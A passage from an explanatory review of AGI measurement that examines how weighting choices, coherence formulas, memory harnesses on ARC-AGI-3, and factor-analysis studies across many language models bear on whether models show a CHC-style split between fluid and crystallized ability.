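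Human memory tests similarly forbid note-taking. A person's memory is clearly separate from their notebook, but in an AI system the boundary depends on how engineers build it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A system that wrote notes to a file and reread them in the next session could pass many of the same tests. The rules ban external tools and give internet search as the example, so a grader would have to decide whether the file counts as a tool, and as many as 10 points could depend on that decision.

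### How much the total depends on the formula

CHC theory gives no reason to weight the ten abilities equally. "A Definition of AGI" uses equal weights to emphasise breadth and says that other choices could be reasonable. One alternative is to merge general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, since all three consist largely of learned knowledge and skills. That would leave eight equally weighted abilities, and GPT-5's score on the merged ability would be (9 + 10 + 10) / 3 ≈ 9.7.

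| | Ten equal abilities | Eight equal abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 47% |
| Gain | 30 points | 28 points |

GPT-5's score falls from above the halfway mark to below it, even though no answers have changed. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 stays almost the same, so the score is more useful for comparing generations than for measuring how close a system is to AGI.

Any weighted average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores as fractions of 1, then

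AGI(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise unevenness more. Two abilities at 90% and 10% average 50% when p = 1, 30% as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 18% when p = −1 (the harmonic mean). The coherence score is the average over the whole range:

coherence = ½ ∫ AGI(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati applied this to the first version's scores.

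| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

A single zero makes the formula's result 0 whenever p is 0 or negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5's score depends heavily on this replacement value. Its current profile has one zero, and the formula gives it about 23%, but counting that zero as 1% would raise the score to about 36%. If long-term memory storage improved to 30% and nothing else changed, coherence would rise to about 54%, although the ordinary total would rise by only 3 points. The low score mainly reflects how severely one chooses to penalize a single missing ability.

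Fourati also argues that his scores agree better with hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 got about 6% on a different test. This is weak support because he uses a different benchmark for each model, and there is no reason why percentages on unrelated scales should match. His appeal to human psychology is also weak, because the positive manifold describes differences between people and does not show how far one weakness limits a machine.

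Still, the worry behind the measure is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues share it. They warn that their total score could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

### Whether the items measure the same abilities

The profile is only as reliable as its individual scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) audited several kinds of AGI definition in June 2026 and rated the CHC-based one highly for its testability, breadth and clear human standard. But the audit distinguishes between a repeatable procedure and a valid one. Long use with people does not establish construct validity or measurement invariance for machines. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the adapted items measure the same property in people and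 machines, and whether memory, tools and prompts are comparable enough for the scores to mean the same thing.

The audit is one person's conceptual analysis, with no new test data or second rater. The high mark for testability also seems generous, because the criterion asks for outcomes on which competent people would agree, and "A Definition of AGI" expects graders to differ.

GPT-4o scored 150 on the Wechsler working memory index, but the newer GPT-5 gets only 4 out of 10 for working memory in "A Definition of AGI". These scores come from different tests as well as different models. The paper gives only 2 of its 10 points for remembering and manipulating text, and GPT-5 earns both. The other 8 are for sounds, images, video and combinations of them. In people, scores on one kind of material help predict scores on the others, so using a single label for all of them does little harm. For these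 models, the label hides large differences in how well they handle each kind.

### Later models and rival definitions

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have improved greatly on tests related to individual parts of the profile, most visibly adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues relate adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* earlier reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

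In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the system preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. At the same maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the other. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

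Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only half right to credit the higher figure to the software around the model, because that software preserved the model's own reasoning, which would have been little use if it had been poor. The higher figure is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. In that setup, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Still, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with its own notes alone.

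A change in memory changed a score for adapting to new problems by about 36 points. Testers can switch part of a model's memory on or off, so a reasoning score is incomplete without a description of the model's memory.

Even this leap would barely change the AGI Score. If a grader accepted ARC-AGI-3 as proof of adaptation, it would add 1 point to GPT-5's score, and full marks for induction would add 2 more, for a total of 60%. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, would add nothing because GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics. Of GPT-5's 43 missing points, 16 are for long-term memory, and most of the rest are for working memory, vision, hearing and speed.

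Other definitions would give those advances far more weight. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, though it does not claim that Astra qualifies. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades depth and breadth of performance separately, and OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work. Aguilera Briones considered the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under the CHC-based definition, which also compares AI with a well-educated adult but requires the full range of abilities.

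The dispute became public after Astra's release. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC-AGI result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected Astra to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. Under the definition Marcus co-signed, Huang and Brockman would also need to show that Astra can retell a story in a new session two days later to support their claim.

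## Whether the fluid and crystallized split appears in data from many models

"A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-5 separate scores for knowledge and on-the-spot reasoning because psychologists separate the two in people. Researchers can look for the same separation in AI models by using the psychologists' method, with models as the test takers and benchmarks as the tests. They calculate how benchmark scores correlate across many models, then use factor analysis to group the benchmarks. If models have a fluid ability distinct from their crystallized knowledge, reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with one another than with knowledge benchmarks.

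### 591 models and 12 tests

The most direct attempt to test this is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (2024), by David Ilić, an independent researcher, and the psychologist Gilles Gignac. They took their scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, which listed 3,862 models in March 2024. Many were variants of one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed the most similar ones and kept 591, most of them small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters. They then sorted 12 tests into four CHC abilities.

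| CHC ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | HellaSwag; GSM8K; elementary maths (reasoning items) |
| Domain-specific knowledge (Gkn) | Law and ethics; health; miscellaneous |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | European history; US history; Winogrande |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Statistics, algebra and econometrics; elementary maths (other items); mixed school maths |

Domain-specific knowledge is closely related to crystallized knowledge. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, such as what a woman does next when her dog is trying to avoid a bath. GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. In Winogrande, the model reads that John moved a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and has to say whether the garage or the backyard is small.

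Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73 and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 and 40 to 50% in people. Some of this difference comes from the tests themselves, because the battery had no spatial, memory or speed tests, and several of its tests had hundreds or thousands of items, which reduces measurement error. The six shortest tests had an average correlation of 0.63, which is close to the 0.55 to 0.60 found in people for the verbal tests in the Wechsler battery, a fairer comparison.

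When Ilić and Gignac fitted the four-ability model, it failed because two of the abilities had negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a general factor plus one smaller factor for all the knowledge and reading tests, with no fluid factor. Reading and knowledge are closely related in people too. In a study of 6,701 schoolchildren that they cite, reading and domain knowledge correlated at 0.91 after correcting for measurement error.

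| | HellaSwag ("fluid") | Elementary maths ("fluid") | GSM8K ("fluid") |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag ("fluid") | | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K ("fluid") | 0.58 | 0.62 | |
| Winogrande (reading) | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Health (knowledge) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Statistics and algebra (quantitative knowledge) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The three "fluid" tests correlate at 0.55 with one another on average, but at 0.74 with the three knowledge tests. Each also correlates most strongly with a test from another category. A fluid ability should produce the opposite pattern, with the three tests correlating more strongly with one another than with tests from other categories.

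This result is stronger evidence against the test labels than against the split between fluid and crystallized ability. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag as sequential reasoning, which in CHC theory, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe it, means deduction. But picking the likely continuation of a scene about a dog that dislikes baths requires no deduction, only knowledge of how such scenes usually go. It is also very close to what language models learn to do in training. The other two "fluid" tests depend on school arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac admit that their fluid tests were "at best, acceptable" and that none resembled Raven's matrices.

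Ilić and Gignac divided the elementary maths questions into reasoning items and knowledge items, but the knowledge items do not seem to fall clearly on either side of the fluid and crystallized split. They correlate at 0.62 with GSM8K, a "fluid" test, and at 0.63 and 0.65 with the other tests of quantitative knowledge. The reasoning and knowledge items correlate with each other at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the table, which looks like evidence for the split, but the two sets are also among the shortest tests in the battery, with only 51 and 41 items.

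### A reasoning factor that rests on two models

An earlier, smaller study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, came closer to finding the split. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks without deciding in advance which tasks belonged together. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

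School maths and abstract pattern puzzles loaded on the reasoning factor, while factual recall and most reading tasks loaded on comprehension, which is roughly the division between fluid and crystallized ability. HellaSwag, which this team labelled domain knowledge, had a loading of 0.88 on comprehension and −0.04 on reasoning, which supports the view that Ilić and Gignac mislabelled it. Model size correlated more strongly with comprehension (0.70) than with reasoning (0.51). Training a model to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50).

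The statistical fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, although a second method better suited to small samples also gave three factors. A bigger worry is that two of the 29 models, both versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning scores. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while the next model scored 1.04 and 23 models scored below zero. The factor therefore largely reflects the tasks on which these two beat the other models. This would explain why spotting toxic comments had a loading of 0.83 on reasoning, while two tests of deduction had only 0.40 and 0.28.

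### Progress as a source of correlation

Benchmarks can also correlate simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose two older and two newer models take two tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 20 | 30 |
| Older model B | 30 | 20 |
| Newer model C | 80 | 90 |
| Newer model D | 90 | 80 |

Within each generation, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other, and the correlation is −1. Across all four models the correlation is 0.95, so the first principal component explains (1 + 0.95) / 2, or about 97%, of the variance. Pooling the scores of five-year-olds and adults would cause the same problem, which is one reason IQ norms compare people of the same age.

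Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the size of this effect in major models released between 2019 and 2025. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he subtracted each benchmark's linear trend over time, it explained 77%, and all the correlations were still positive. This suggests that progress inflates the general factor but probably does not create it. But a linear trend is a rough correction because models released in the same month can differ widely in size and cost.

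Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer sees a hint of two factors in this period, "depth of search" and "breadth of recall", which would be the closest match yet to fluid and crystallized intelligence. He says that four models cannot confirm them. Data from four models is hardly even suggestive, because four unrelated tests would typically give a first component explaining around 60% of the variance by chance. The names are also doubtful, because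 the "search" group includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that was not among the four benchmarks, and the "recall" group includes school maths and programming.

The earlier decline has somewhat better support. With GPQA added, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer thinks AI companies had begun to specialise. The decline could also have occurred because the models were approaching full marks on the easier benchmarks. The remaining differences between models would then be small and partly noise, which lowers correlations even if no company specialises.

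Krakauer also reports that most correlations turn negative once the first component is removed, and interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. But arithmetic alone produces that result, because these tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero. With k tests of equal variance, the remaining correlations then average −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests and close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

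### Model size and the choice of units

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) makes the stronger claim that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models did worse than the average person. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the variation predicted by the number of parameters.

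That is still about the level psychologists find in people, so size alone does not explain the positive manifold. Size also predicts only 47% of the differences between models on the dominant factor, and models of equal size can differ a great deal. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) compares two models with 32 billion parameters each. QwQ-32B, the one specialised for reasoning, scored more than 20% higher on average.

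Kearns's main evidence is that the dominant factor breaks up in a better model of the data. With raw scores, it explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In Kearns's preferred model, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But this model makes two changes at once. It includes the number of parameters, and it also converts each score B, on a task where guessing yields c, into

log [ (B − c) / (1 − B) ]

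On a test with four options, a rise from 30% to 40% or from 85% to 95% adds 1.25 on the new scale, but a rise from 60% to 70% adds only 0.54. Kearns also fitted a version that used the new scale but left out model size, and its three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of units alone had broken up the dominant factor. Hernández-Orallo's capability scores also depend on the choice of units.

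None of the three factors looks fluid or crystallized. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and recommending films, the second includes both formal fallacies and sarcasm, and the third involves tracking changes over many steps and is strong mainly in the largest models. Kearns argues that CHC theory cannot be applied to language models without distorting the theory. These results are compatible with that claim, but Kearns did not fit a CHC model, and few of the 19 tasks test plain factual knowledge, so a crystallized factor was unlikely to appear.

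All these studies also treat each model as a separate individual. Developers often make new models by adjusting an existing one, and a hundred adjusted copies are closer to one person tested a hundred times than to a hundred people. Ilić and Gignac filtered out models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but this filter misses copies with completely new names. Their results barely changed when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models instead of 591, but all three samples could contain adjusted copies of the same model.

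Unrelated companies train their models on much of the same internet text. A model trained on more of that text will tend to score higher on benchmarks of history, medicine and maths, and its training data may also include more of the test questions. Scores on those benchmarks would then correlate because of differences in training data, whether or not the models have any general ability to solve problems.

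### Intelligence or achievement

Some psychometricians would object even if the samples were better. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a new goal. They say a proper test must be new to the test taker, who ideally doesn't know what type of question to expect. They count success on familiar material as achievement or expertise, and they think the evidence on AI supports "artificial achievement" much better than artificial intelligence.

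The 12 tests that Gignac later used with Ilić do not clearly meet this demanding standard. Their questions had been public for years, and many of the models had probably trained on similar ones. The study may therefore have contained no test of fluid reasoning by Gignac's own definition, even if some tests were labeled that way.

Gignac and Szodorai also use "AGI" unusually, to mean the variance that AI systems' scores on different tasks have in common, like g in people, rather than a human level of performance. A population of very weak models could show AGI in this sense if the models that were better at one task were also better at the others. Krakauer's figures would mean that there was less of this shared variance in late 2024 than a year earlier, although the models had improved. "A Definition of AGI" measures something different, and a system's AGI Score does not depend on how other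 systems perform.

Ilić and Gignac chose the more cautious term "artificial general ability" and left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Krakauer incorrectly reports that they decided it was achievement and named the factor "Artificial General Achievement". Their data could not have shown which it was, because wider training and better reasoning would both raise scores on many tests together.

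A more promising approach is to vary how new the problems are to the model. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) did this with chess positions, which can be more or less similar to what a model is likely to have seen. Performance fell steadily as the positions became less familiar. In the least familiar positions, models without extended reasoning played no better than random, and all the models proposed illegal moves much more often. Newer models played better, but progress was slower on unfamiliar positions. This is good evidence that recall and reasoning can be separated in models, at least in chess. It also suggests that novelty is a matter of degree, which makes it hard to draw a strict line between achievement and intelligence.

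### Defining the split by function

The split can also be defined without correlations, by when a model acquires the solution to a problem. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defines crystallized understanding as what training has fixed in the model, and fluid understanding as the ability to find a new principle during use.

Their main example is a small model that learned to add on a loop of 113 numbers, the way one adds hours on a clock. On this loop 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get new sums right. Researchers examined its internal workings and found that it had developed a general method that turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

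Beckmann and Queloz count a model's method for solving sums as crystallized, even though it works on sums the model has never seen, because the method no longer changes once training ends. On their definition, a test of fluid reasoning therefore needs new rules as well as new items. They call the ARC puzzles the main test of this kind and describe language models as weak at them, but GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 make that judgement seem outdated.

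The definition also allows experiments on a single model, much as neurologists study the effects of brain injuries. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who removed the weights that matter only for a few particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

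This is more direct evidence of separate mechanisms than any of the factor analyses, and it does not depend on which other models are in the sample. But the separation is between memorised facts and reusable methods, both of which come from training. A model that can still reason after losing its facts may be relying on methods like the one for adding on a loop, which Beckmann and Queloz would call crystallized.
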